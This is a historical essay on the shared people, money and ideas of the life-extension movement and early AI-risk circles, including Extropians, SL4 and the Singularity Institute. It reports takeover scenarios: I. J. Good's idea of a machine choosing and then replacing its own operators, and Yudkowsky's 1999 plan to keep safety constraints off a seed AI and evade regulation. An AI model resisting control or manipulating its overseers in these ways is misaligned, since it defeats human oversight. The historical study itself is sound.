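# People and Money Shared by the Life-Extension Movement and the Early AI-Risk Community

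## What did the two movements believe, and what did they share?

People and organisations in the life-extension movement work to lengthen human life far beyond its present limit, by treating ageing or by preserving the dead. The early AI-risk community consisted of programmers, philosophers and amateurs who warned, mostly between the 1990s and the early 2010s, that a machine much cleverer than people might destroy them. Both groups were small, and they overlapped. Many who belonged to both were transhumanists, who held that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing.

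Eric Drexler, an engineer from MIT, discussed both sets of ideas in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book about nanotechnology, the proposed craft of building things atom by atom. He wrote about curing ageing, freezing the dead and the danger of advanced AI before the Extropians, the mostly libertarian transhumanists around Max More, came together in the late 1980s.

### Repairing the old and storing the dead

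One route to a much longer life is to repair the damage of ageing. Drexler called ageing "fundamentally no different from any other physical disorder". He attributed brittle bones, wrinkles and poor memory to damaged molecules and misplaced structures, and argued that machines small enough to enter a cell and correct those structures would restore youth. The English gerontologist Aubrey de Grey later proposed a programme that does not need such machines. His Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS, sorts the damage into a few kinds and seeks a therapy for each.

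Neither de Grey's argument nor Drexler's required the first treatments to work completely. Michael Bess, in *Strategies for Radically Increasing the Human Healthspan*, quotes de Grey's book *Ending Aging*, which says early therapies need only "give us time to make them work better". If a treatment at sixty adds twenty healthy years, researchers have twenty years to find the next one. Drexler had earlier made the same argument using the example of a thirty-year-old American in the mid-1980s, who could expect almost fifty more years of life according to actuarial tables. He thought the medicine of 2010, 2020 and 2030 would probably keep that person alive into the 2040s or 2050s, and he thought rejuvenation possible by then, though he called any dates guesses. That person would now be about seventy, and doctors still cannot reverse ageing. The argument's weakness is that each round of therapy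 has to arrive before the last one wears off, and nothing guarantees that it will.

Two charities paid for de Grey's programme, one after the other. The Methuselah Foundation, which he built up with the entrepreneur David Gobel in the early 2000s, became known for a prize for unusually long-lived laboratory mice. The SENS Research Foundation took over the programme in 2009. It ran its own laboratory in California and gave grants to university scientists.

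The other route is cryonics, which means storing a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope that future technology can revive them. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, proposed it in a 1962 book. As Drexler restated the reasoning, suspending a patient and reviving one are separate problems, and the present generation has to solve only the first. Memory and personality depend on durable structures in the brain, so if cold preserves those structures, the patient can wait until the repair machines exist.

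Alcor, a nonprofit that Fred and Linda Chamberlain founded in California in 1972, provides this service. When a member is close to death, Alcor can send a team to the bedside, which starts work once a doctor has declared legal death. Alcor then stores the body, or only the head, in liquid nitrogen in Arizona. Most members pay through life insurance. In October 2023 Alcor had 1,927 members, 222 of them dead and in storage. Nobody has revived a patient, and many scientists regard the practice as quackery. Drexler granted that no experiment could yet demonstrate a revival, but he thought it arrogant to demand one, since that assumes medicine has nearly reached its limits. His argument is partly fair, but it means that members have to take revival on trust.

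### The case against death

Anti-deathism is the view that death, including death from old age, is a great evil and that people should end it if they can.

1. A healthy life that someone wants to go on living is good for that person.
2. Death takes away all the good years the person would otherwise have had, and it does so at ninety as well as at thirty.
3. Ageing is a physical process, and technology can in principle repair it.
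4. If people can end something that robs almost everyone of so much, at an acceptable cost, they should.
5. So people should work to end death from ageing.

The second premise is a respectable philosophical position, and Thomas Nagel defended a version of it in 1970. The third depends on uncertain scientific progress. The phrase "at an acceptable cost" in the fourth matters because it leaves open how much danger a person should accept for the sake of a cure.

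The usual objection to life extension is that death gives life its meaning. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, opens its chapter on "Ageless Bodies" by granting that people have long dreamed of defying death. The council's chairman, Leon Kass, was a leading critic of that dream. He thought our choices matter because our time is short, so someone who would live forever has little reason to marry, finish a book or forgive a brother today. The philosopher Bernard Williams worried instead that the desires that give a person reasons to live would eventually run out and leave only boredom.

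Drexler already had most of the standard replies. He did not promise immortality, because accidents and physics would still kill people eventually. Even a person with a thousand years would have a deadline. He also thought that cutting lifespans to thirty would plainly be bad, which makes it harder to defend the belief that eighty years happens to be the right amount. He noticed that people who want to go "when their time comes" generally agree that it has not come so long as they can choose more life. These replies work well against Kass but less well against Williams, since nobody has lived long enough to find out whether a very long life becomes boring.

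Advocates answered the social objections more briefly. They conceded that longer lives add people, but argued that a population growing exponentially will exhaust any finite stock of resources even if its members die young. Someone who chose to die early to help would delay the crisis by only a fraction of a second. To the worry that stubborn old people would run the world, they replied that the young could leave for new settlements in space, and that rejuvenated brains might stay more flexible than old ones.

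In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk to the Lake Tahoe Life Extension Festival, Drexler (1985) also tried to explain why so many people resist the idea of life extension. Other speakers had complained of "deathism", the habit of accepting death. Drexler thought it was an old adaptation, because for all of history anyone who tried to escape death wasted effort and did worse than neighbours who got on with the harvest. This explanation is plausible, but it can't show that the deathists are wrong, since the fear of death has an evolutionary origin too.

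### The claim about dangerous machines

The AI-risk claim is older than most people suppose. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, provides dates for its steps.

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. Such a machine is called a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far more capable than any human in practically every field.

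The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1959 that a machine good enough at design could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called what would follow an "explosion". Later writers called the expected result the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to predict.

The machines may also pursue goals that are not ours. Good thought the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people. This can go wrong without any malice, as in a story Jack Williamson published in 1947, where robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. Good also did not trust people's ability to switch a machine off. In 1970 he pointed out that a clever machine could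 recommend its own operators, choose well-paid older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute took up the problem after 2000, gave the name Friendly AI to a superintelligence built so that its goals are good for people.

None of these steps concerns ageing. A person can accept all of them and still think death at eighty-five is natural, and someone who finds the AI argument absurd can still sign up with Alcor. Neither view implies the other, so something else drew the two causes together.

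### Why superintelligence looks like the quickest cure

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes from 1988, offers a better clue. Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threaten our existence but wanted to keep developing them anyway. He argued that a deadly virus or an asteroid would come sooner or later, and that only a fast-growing civilisation could hope to survive it. The argument becomes much more urgent if ageing replaces the asteroid, because ageing is certain and most readers will face it in their lifetimes.

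Drexler had calculated how much an electronic brain could speed up the development of machines that repair cells. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, so he reasoned that a brain rebuilt in electronics should think about a million times faster. Even if human scientists would need a million years to develop the machines, as a committed pessimist might think, the electronic brain could do the same work in one year. He pictured a device the size of a coffee mug that would finish a year of an engineer's design work every ten seconds, while drawing fifteen megawatts and discharging three tons of boiling-hot cooling water every minute.

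This calculation is doubtful because research also depends on experiments, and fast thinking does not make a mouse age faster or a clinical trial end sooner. Drexler answered that molecular machines would behave predictably enough for calculation to replace many tests, and that tiny instruments could run a million of the remaining tests at once. But that assumes working nanotechnology, which the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2003 was physically impossible in the form Drexler wanted. The single-year estimate should probably be dropped in favour of the weaker claim that if ageing is a hard research problem, then a machine that does research better than people is the most valuable thing an anti-deathist could ask for.

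Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who wrote the foreword to Drexler's book, went further in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* He observed that average lifespans had risen greatly since ancient Rome, but the maximum did not seem to have increased. Benjamin Franklin reached 84, and outside legend nobody has lived twice as long. Minsky concluded that the future he had in mind could not be achieved through biology.

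The two beliefs can conflict over how soon to build superintelligence. People who want a cure for ageing soon have a reason to want superintelligence soon, but those who fear an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, have a reason to wait. Which reason is stronger depends partly on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, we should judge outcomes by what they do for people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. Most of those people will die of ageing anyway if no cure comes. On an impersonal view, possible future lives count too, even if our choices decide whether they come to exist, so the loss from extinction also includes every later generation.

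### Drexler's book and the Foresight Institute

Drexler devoted the fifth chapter of his 1986 book to thinking machines. He warned that "Advanced AI systems could maneuver people out of existence", but he also hoped that they could help to build a better world. Much of his worry was about who would control the machines, because a country that got automated engineering first might gain a sudden and massive military lead. He did not think anyone could stop the research except a world state of immense power, a prospect he found horrifying. Muehlhauser's timeline lists only novel arguments and omits the book. The book was unusual for the other ideas it presented alongside these arguments.

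Drexler promises the end of ageing in the seventh chapter, defends long life in the eighth, and argues for cryonics in the ninth. He treats cryonics as a gamble with a reasonable cost and excellent technical odds. Most of the uncertainty, he thinks, is whether humanity will survive, develop the technology and revive the dead. Anyone who reasons this way has a personal medical reason to worry about the end of the world. Drexler makes the connection between the two causes explicit, as he expects the hope of a long life to "spur efforts to prepare for the dangers ahead".

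Drexler wanted nanotechnology later rather than sooner, and told his audience at Lake Tahoe that they would live longer that way. He said that when he first looked at the scanning tunnelling microscope in 1982, he had kept quiet about it because its ability to place a needle with atomic precision might be a shortcut to a dangerous technology. Cryonics makes this caution consistent with wanting to live longer, because people who expect to be preserved in liquid nitrogen can wait for the cure. But he did not want to delay so long that hostile governments developed the technology first. In the 1990 afterword to *Engines*, he favoured an early start, arguing that a poorer technical base would mean slower progress and more time for debate.

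In the talk, Drexler advised the life-extensionists not to ask strangers whether they wanted to avoid death, but to let them get interested in nanotechnology and its dangers first and then "reap the resulting harvest of interest in cryonics". Members of his study group at MIT had become convinced immortalists this way, as a side effect. He said that as a student he had written the cryonicists off as probably "a bunch of crazies", and that he changed his mind only after working on molecular machines. This suggests that the dangers were not bait, as a suspicious reader could conclude. The account is his own and was given to a friendly audience, but the rest of the talk shows real alarm about weapons and tyranny.

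The Foresight Institute says that Christine Peterson and Drexler founded it in 1986, the year the book was published; other histories add James Bennett as a founder. Peterson had signed up with Alcor in the mid-1980s. It is safe to infer that the institute grew out of the book, since Drexler had written that it was not too soon to start building institutions to deal with such dangers, and both of his later afterwords give Foresight's address. Foresight sponsored the first major conference on nanotechnology in October 1989. Alcor also grew, from about 50 members in 1985 to 300 in 1990. Some of that growth probably came from Drexler's readers, and some from the publicity around Alcor's fight with a county coroner.

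### The organisations by date

- **1972:** Fred and Linda Chamberlain found Alcor.
- **1986:** Peterson and Drexler found the Foresight Institute.
- **1991:** The Extropians mailing list opens, by Muehlhauser's dating.
- **1998:** The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association.
- **2000:** Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute.
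- **Early 2000s:** Gobel and de Grey build up the Methuselah Foundation.
- **2005:** Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- **2006:** The blog Overcoming Bias begins. The rationalist community grows up around it and, from 2009, around LessWrong.
- **2009:** The SENS Research Foundation takes over de Grey's programme.
- **January 2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

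## What happened on the Extropians mailing list?

Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor. According to *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan's 1995 cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor while studying at Oxford in the mid-1980s. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. There he met another graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, and they started a journal called *Extropy*. They meant the word as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. *The Politics of Transhumanism* lists life extension first among the goals they attached to extropy.

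The magazine's first issue, in the late summer of 1988, had a print run of fifty copies. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) dates the email list to 1991, the first conference to 1994 and the website to 1996. The website replaced the printed magazine a year later. More and Bell also founded the Extropy Institute, a nonprofit that in 1995 consisted of an upstairs office in More's apartment in Marina del Rey. It then had about 360 paid-up members, with another 500 people following the list, and More admitted that it barely had enough money to keep going. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it went online, which fits McClellan's figures only if most subscribers never joined the institute.

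### Five principles, and where death comes in

Max More wrote the movement's creed and kept revising it. The wiki page *Principles Of Extropy* collects old wordings, including version 2.5, in which the initials of the five principles spell BEST DO IT SO.

1. Boundless Expansion: more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness, "an unlimited lifespan", an end to political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, and growth out into the universe.
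2. Self-Transformation: continual moral, intellectual and physical self-improvement, including changes to the body and brain.
3. Dynamic Optimism: positive expectations as a spur to action, without blind faith or "stagnant pessimism".
4. Intelligent Technology: science and technology as the way past the "natural" limits of biology, culture and environment.
5. Spontaneous Order: decentralised and voluntary ways of running a society, with tolerance, long-term thinking and individual liberty.

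More included the defeat of death in the first principle, as one limit among several, rather than giving it a principle of its own. In version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), he changed "unlimited" to "indefinite", which is a little more modest, since an indefinite life can still end in an accident. But he also moved ageing to the front of the document, where he writes that transhumanists "challenge the inevitability of aging and death". Further down, he calls it absurd to meekly accept natural limits on lifespan.

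He also thought that people with much longer lives might manage resources more intelligently and take fewer reckless chances. He had put this more bluntly to McClellan when explaining why Extropians should care about the environment: "It's not our children and grandchildren we're worried about. It's ourselves." Drexler had said much the same about the hope of a long life and the dangers of technology. The argument gives a fairly selfish person a reason to care about the year 2500, but only if that person expects to be alive then.

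In the 1998 principles, More welcomed artificial intelligence. He listed it with life-extending biosciences, molecular nanotechnology and a dozen other technologies that would speed the change from human to posthuman. He wrote that such innovation "excites rather than frightens us". He favoured developing powerful technologies carefully, but in the same sentence he promised that Extropians would neither stifle evolutionary advancement nor cringe before the unfamiliar.

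The AI researcher Ben Goertzel attacked the fifth principle, the libertarian one, on the list in July 1996. Goertzel (1996) pointed out that people who call an order good merely because a society tends to settle into it have only defined "good" to suit themselves. They would need a separate standard and an argument that stable orders meet it. That September More told the list that he would drop the principle, and it was gone by version 3.1 of *Principles of Extropy*, which includes "Open Society" among its seven principles. Dee (1996), a newcomer who had first taken the principle to be about complexity and evolution, quoted More's announcement along with another member's regret at losing his favourite principle. Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, replied that it did have implications for AI and medicine, and gave the brain as an example of complexity that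 nobody designs from above (Sandberg 1996).

In 1998, after the principle was gone, More still rejected central control by "self-proclaimed experts", arguing that no group of experts can understand an economy full of people like themselves. Someone who believes that will find it hard to ask a government, or anyone else, to hold back a dangerous machine.

### Who was there

Extropians had fun with all this. They greeted each other with "Upward and Outward!" and had a handshake that ended with both people reaching for the sky. They took names like Jay Prime Positive, called death "de-animation" and called the news media's appetite for catastrophe "disasturbation". McClellan was writing an amused Sunday feature and picked colourful people, so they were probably not typical subscribers. His reporting on cryonics is more useful. After a car crash, Regina Pancake, who worked for a company that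 made props for science-fiction films, had signed up to be frozen. She came to the movement through cryonics, as McClellan says many members did. Romana Machado, who worked at Apple, had published a list of five things a person could do to fight entropy: care for the mind, care for the body, make a financial plan, learn self-defence and sign a cryonics contract.

The most committed members met on the list. The surviving archive of the original list holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. Besides Goertzel and Sandberg, it includes posts by Robin Hanson, an economist; Hal Finney, a programmer who later became one of the first users of Bitcoin; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was seventeen in the autumn of 1996. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, took part and still hosts an index to the archive. Others answered Nick Bostrom by name in the argument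 of September 1998, so he took part in it. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, contributed to a set of Extropian forecasts in 1995. Extropy Institute's *Support our future* lists conferences from 1994 on, and Szabo spoke at the fifth.

Lists of famous Extropians on the web are longer than this one but less reliable. Goertzel names Marvin Minsky, Eric Drexler, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* as people behind the movement, but that doesn't mean they all posted to the list. Members certainly read some of them. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* gives ten books that cover the basics of Extropian thought, including Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* and a libertarian classic by David Friedman.

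### The argument of September 1998

By 1998 subscribers had been discussing the Singularity for years while meaning different things by it. Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, tried to fix this by asking everyone to criticise one version, that of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the word. Hanson later put fifteen of the posts on his university web page.

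Finney (1998) disputed a favourite argument that nobody today can predict anything about posthumans because they will stand as far above people as people stand above insects. A butterfly does not understand humans, he argued, but its crude model of the world treats a large moving animal as a possible threat, and by fleeing it often does the right thing. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches do very well around people with equally crude models. Humans might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts, and Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution could be of this kind. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be known, but it is not comforting, because the insects in his example that thrive beside humans are mostly ones humans have failed to exterminate.

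Vinge and Hanson also disagreed about speed. Vinge expected machines that could simulate the world faster than brains do, and thought progress would look vertical to humans. Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while the "processor", the human brain, ran at the same speed throughout. He added that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the growth of the world economy.

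Finney replied that computers might not have mattered yet because the world had too little computing power. If that power kept growing at the usual rate, he argued, it would overtake the total power of human brains within a few decades, and then exceed it by thousands and millions of times. If the machines also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, the ability to solve problems should grow about as much. Hanson granted the premise for the sake of argument and worked out that the economy would then double perhaps every two years. That would be astonishing, but he was not sure it was fast enough to be Vinge's scenario. He added that societies had always had more new ideas than they could absorb, so having many more need not change much.

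Hanson thought the nearest thing to a coherent argument for an explosion was Yudkowsky's, from a web essay called *Staring Into the Singularity*. Researchers double the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose that around 2035 computers match human minds and take over the research. They need two years for the next doubling. Now they think twice as fast, so the following two years of work take one calendar year, the next take six months, and so on. The total is

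2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which computing power is infinite.

Hanson asked what was supposed to set the pace of hardware improvement. If it was the thinking power of all humanity, then hardware should have improved as the population grew. But for most of history it did not improve at all, and the tripling of the population since 1930 had not shortened the doubling times to match. If it was only the thinking power of hardware designers, then doubling their number next year should halve the time to the next generation of chips, which he didn't think anyone would expect.

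Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen, gave up the calculation at once. He wrote that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that it was not plausible as a forecast. He still held that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and that such processes run to extremes. Given a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and computing power equal to a human brain, he thought he could have an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He believed it would happen because "I, personally, think I can do it."

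Hanson had the better argument on the arithmetic, but neither he nor anyone else refuted the point about feedback. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, did weaken it considerably. He wrote that engineers already used chips to design the next chips, so the loop had been running for years. He could see why it gave exponential growth but not why it should become explosive. Sullivan also argued that superhuman intelligence had arrived long ago in the form of companies, since no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747.

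Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement about growth rested on a disagreement about the nature of intelligence. Yudkowsky expected what Hanson called "a few big wins", a handful of insights that would make a machine far more intelligent than people. Hanson thought the history of AI pointed instead to a great many small insights that take years of reading and experience to collect. John Clark, who posted often, asked what would happen if a machine collected a billion small insights very quickly, and Hanson said he would first need to hear a reason to expect that. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued the same question at length ten years later on the blog Overcoming Bias. Some of the vocabulary of the later AI-risk debate was already in use. In a message that Hanson passed on, Vinge distinguished between a "hard takeoff", a "soft takeoff" and no Singularity at all. He considered a very hard takeoff most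 likely, followed by the possibility that people would never learn to manage complex software.

Hanson was displeased because he had wanted a definite claim to test. He concluded that Vinge only meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and gave up, writing "Uncle". Yudkowsky summed up the discussion in a parody of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to each expert in terms of his own field and the experts "are still debating".

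### Did they think it would be dangerous?

None of the fifteen posts contains an argument that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone. The danger comes up only in asides. Finney imagined some people racing ahead while others hung back, called it "social shear", and noted in brackets that shear strain often ends in catastrophe. In the last post of the selection, Mitchell Porter joked that he had settled all the open questions by flipping a coin. His answers are a fair list of what people later worried about: a superintelligence would not raise humans to its own level, it was uncertain whether it would leave them alone, and Bostrom's "singleton" thesis was right that the world will end up under a single decision-maker at the highest level.

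Moravec, whom Goertzel calls an "Extropian stalwart and hero", was franker in a 1993 interview that Goertzel retells. When the critic Mark Dery asked what robots would do to society, Moravec answered that it hardly mattered what people did, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that what mattered in the long run was what remained. Goertzel thought Moravec was partly playing devil's advocate, but the remark still disturbed him, and he couldn't reconcile it with More's picture of a future superman overflowing with benevolence.

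It is even stranger that people who paid for cryonics in the hope of not dying admired someone who was unconcerned about the end of humanity. The likeliest explanation is uploading, the hoped-for copying of a human mind into a computer. More expected people to merge with their technology in a "posthuman synthesis", and if people become the machines, nobody is left behind. For people afraid of ageing, an upload is a way to survive, and for forecasters it is also a form of machine intelligence that speeds up with every new chip. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* lists "If Uploads Come First", an article Hanson wrote for *Extropy* in 1994. In the 1998 exchange, Vinge said an advantage of uploading was that it avoided most people's arguments that superhuman minds are impossible.

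For many Extropians, a longer life and superhuman intelligence were nearly the same project. I base my explanation of why the risk got so little attention in 1998 mainly on this overlap. The comfort it offered depends on brain copying coming first, which is the condition in Hanson's title. If engineers build a machine mind from scratch before anyone can copy a brain, the people are not inside it, and its goals may have nothing to do with theirs.

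### Ageing, and the trouble with dates

A few days after the Vinge exchange, a newspaper article on life extension reached the list. It quoted a gerontologist named Butler, who complained that longevity enthusiasts were hurting the cause with "outrageous statements that have no basis in fact". The reporter added that futurists rarely worry about exactly how or when their predictions will come true. More objected that he had instead declined to say when a major breakthrough would come, because it depended on discoveries that nobody can time. Hanson (1998) quoted More's complaint and retitled the thread *The Problem with Futurism*.

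More's caution was sensible, but journalists kept asking for dates. In June 1999 Alex Heard, an editor at *Wired*, asked the list why life extension, personal flying machines and head transplants had not arrived, and when they would. Lorrey (1999), a libertarian from New Hampshire, gave his opinion on each and said it mattered more how such technologies shape people's lives.

In 1995 seven Extropians, including Drexler and Szabo, gave their best estimates of when various technologies would arrive. The list included indefinite biological lifespans and self-replicating machines that consume asteroids, neither of which exists at the end of 2026.

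### How SL4 split off

Yudkowsky had wanted to separate the Singularity from the rest of Extropianism almost from the start. In November 1996 he proposed a pamphlet for beginners and argued that the idea would spread faster than Extropian culture because it was "smaller, slimmer, less vulnerable". A newcomer could accept it without the handshake, the economics or the cryonics contract. Finney (1996) replied by tracing the term "Singularity" to Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*.

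In April 1999 Yudkowsky started his own mailing list for "Singularitarians", who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible (he later changed his mind about the speed). Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list its "original parent" and listed three recurring complaints about the Extropians list: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He would approve each member of the new list himself. The movement had plenty of intelligent people but little money, so he was prepared to relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who thought he might be interested.

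He also banned discussion of philosophy, ethics, personal improvement and "whether a future is desirable in principle", and referred anyone who wanted to discuss them back to the Extropians. The last ban is surprising in hindsight, because that question became the focus of his career, but it made sense for a list of people who thought they had already settled it. Goertzel traces the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000 to discussions among these subscribers.

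The SL4 list followed in February 2000. Its name is short for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked ideas about the future by how much they would alarm someone new to them. By March 2000, subscribers were discussing the dangers of new technology. One had forwarded a *Washington Post* report on a prominent technologist's warning that new technologies might cause "something like extinction" within two generations, and Greg A (2000), the head of a small software company, replied that month.

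*My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by someone who moved from the Extropians to SL4, describes the main dispute there as whether a machine with general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The writer eventually agreed, but says that others never did. The memoir was written more than twenty years later, and its writer is unsure who was on the list, so it is weak evidence for exact dates, but it is consistent with the surviving messages.

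The split was friendly. SL4 held its first live chat, in February 2002, on the Extropy Institute's server. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) warned visitors that he might moderate the chat because SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. Subscribers could belong to both lists, and moving the AI discussion to a quieter list did not require anyone to give up on life extension.

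### The Three Hundred

After technical trouble, the Extropians list reopened on a new platform as extropy-chat. Members used it to raise money as well as to argue. On 27 March 2004, a campaigner who writes under the name Reason and founded the website Longevity Meme posted an appeal for Gobel and de Grey's Methuselah Foundation. In *Join The Three Hundred*, Reason (2004) asked readers to pledge $1,000 a year for 25 years, which he worked out as $2.75 a day, about the price of a visit to Starbucks.

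The foundation limited the group to 300 people, after the 300 Spartans who fought at Thermopylae. Each member would give $25,000 in all, so a full group would bring in $300,000 a year and $7.5 million over the whole period. At the time, the foundation's prize for long-lived mice had raised almost $50,000 in cash. Gobel and de Grey, who signed the letter that Reason forwarded, said they wanted a bigger prize fund for the publicity, which they hoped would attract governments and richer donors.

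Nine people, including Reason himself, had joined before the announcement, enough for $9,000 a year. The appeal is good evidence that fundraisers saw the list as a place to find donors, but it is unknown how many subscribers followed him or how much they gave. Yudkowsky had pitched his list to millionaires five years earlier, whereas Reason asked ordinary people for small sums over 25 years and promised that the world would remember their names "for as long as the human race survives".

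In 2006 the institute's board closed it, declaring its mission "essentially completed". The institute had not achieved an unlimited lifespan, a goal in its first principle, but its work as a meeting place was closer to complete. By then the World Transhumanist Association, the Singularity Institute and the Methuselah Foundation were all running, and More had drafted his Proactionary Principle, a case against excessive caution about new technology. The mailing list continued after the institute closed. Its old and new archives together hold about 256,000 messages, and a few people who posted in the 1990s still post to the list.

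## Why did the Singularity Institute first try to hasten AI, and what changed?

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was mostly self-educated, borrowed Vernor Vinge's *True Names* from a library. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, which he sent to the Extropians two years later, he recalled that one sentence in the book, about the point at which the world passes beyond our understanding, had settled how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading the book, he finished the first version of an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. He announced it on 18 November in a post titled *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), recommending it to "all humans on the planet Earth". He called the essay's practical advice the Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

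Eliezer Yudkowsky was seventeen when he urged people to hasten AI. He still held that view when he co-founded the Singularity Institute, but by his mid-twenties he thought that following his advice could have killed everyone.

### Three reasons to hurry

Yudkowsky had at least three reasons for haste, and only one of them was that people were dying.

He believed that superintelligence was good in itself, or more exactly that a superintelligence would know what was good and do it. This is why he called his meaning of life "interim". Nobody yet knew the real one, but a mind far above ours could find out, so the sensible thing to do in the meantime was to build that mind. He also saw no limit to how far above us it would be. Five days before the announcement, Yudkowsky had told the list that smarter beings can invent still smarter ones, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". By the late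 1990s he had worked the moral part up into what he regarded as a proof:

1. Either some things are really worth doing or nothing is.
2. If nothing is, no choice is worse than any other, so we can ignore that case when we decide what to do.
3. If some things are, a sufficiently intelligent mind will discover them and, having understood them, will do them.
4. So building such a mind is right if anything is right.

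This argument has no premise about death, so someone who was content to die at eighty, or who was already immortal, could accept every step.

The reason that does concern death appears in the later revisions of *Staring*. There Yudkowsky wrote that he was fed up with torture chambers, disease, old age and "a planetary death rate of 150,000 sentient beings per day", and that we could end all of it. On this view, each day of delay means a known number of deaths. But he revised the essay several times up to 2001, and he may not have written the passage by November 1996. In the announcement he described an essay about how incomprehensible superhuman minds would be, and did not mention death.

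His remaining reason for hastening AI was fear of nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) expected somebody to develop Drexler's molecular machines in about 2010. Armies would turn them into weapons, and a war might then kill everyone. He thought only a superintelligence could reliably prevent this, so it had to arrive first: "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology."

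To find out which technologies could win that race, he estimated when each would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He expected nanotechnology in about 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. AI would come ten years too late, but he thought money and programmers could speed it up. Uploading would come thirty years too late and was much harder to speed up, so he gave up on it as a way to win. Many Extropians had taken comfort in the idea that people would become the machines, and giving up on uploading removed that comfort. He set 2010 as the target for AI, though he would have preferred 2005. Nobody had built the nanotechnology he feared by the end of 2026, so the deadline behind his plan was wrong by at least sixteen years.

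Yudkowsky mentions the daily deaths only near the end of his technical timeline. He treats ending death as one of the benefits of AI, but does not base the timeline's date on it. In his scenario, the AI develops its own nanotechnology, and tiny machines spread across the world and disable the nuclear weapons. At that point, he wrote, the 150,000 deaths a day would stop abruptly.

He also argued that if nanotechnology came first, people should have space stations ready so that some of humanity would outlive the war. He wrote that the survival of individuals, "including ourselves", had to come second to the survival of the species, which suggests that his own death was not his chief concern.

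The *Plan* is good evidence of why he was in such a hurry in 2000, but not of what he wanted the Singularity for or how much he cared about death. He assumed his readers already knew why a Singularity was desirable, so he had no need to explain. He also advised them not to try to win over the public by "holding out a big carrot, like eternal life or infinite wealth", because people who distrust technology regard such things as unnatural.

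### Two donors from the mailing lists

The *Plan* describes how Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to do so again. He proposed to begin with a new programming language, Flare, followed by a free AI toolkit that companies could use to write and repair their software. He hoped an industry would grow up around the toolkit, as one had around the free operating system Linux, and that thousands of outside programmers would do most of the work. When the seed AI was ready, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps a couple of million dollars. He also suggested keeping a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, since the AI might have trouble renting one without attracting attention.

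He gave very little space to making the machine safe. His "nightmare scenario" was a board of directors that lost its nerve at the last minute and demanded "unworkable Asimov Laws", after the rules that keep the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories obedient. He counted "not meddling with the seed AI" among the risks that a mature person had to take. On the question of who should decide how to program the last AI, he wrote "Well, me, of course", and then gave the more general answer that it should be whoever knew the machine best. If governments tried to regulate AI, the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground. (He now wants governments to shut AI development down, as he wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*.)

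All this required an institute, which Yudkowsky estimated would cost $100,000 to start. He thought $300,000 would support two programmers, including himself, for three years. For comparison, he noted that the Foresight Institute had spent $404,000 in 1997. He expected little money from ordinary members and hoped to find one donor rich enough that "we simply don't have to worry". He also asked for somebody else to run the institute, because he thought he had the wrong personality for it.

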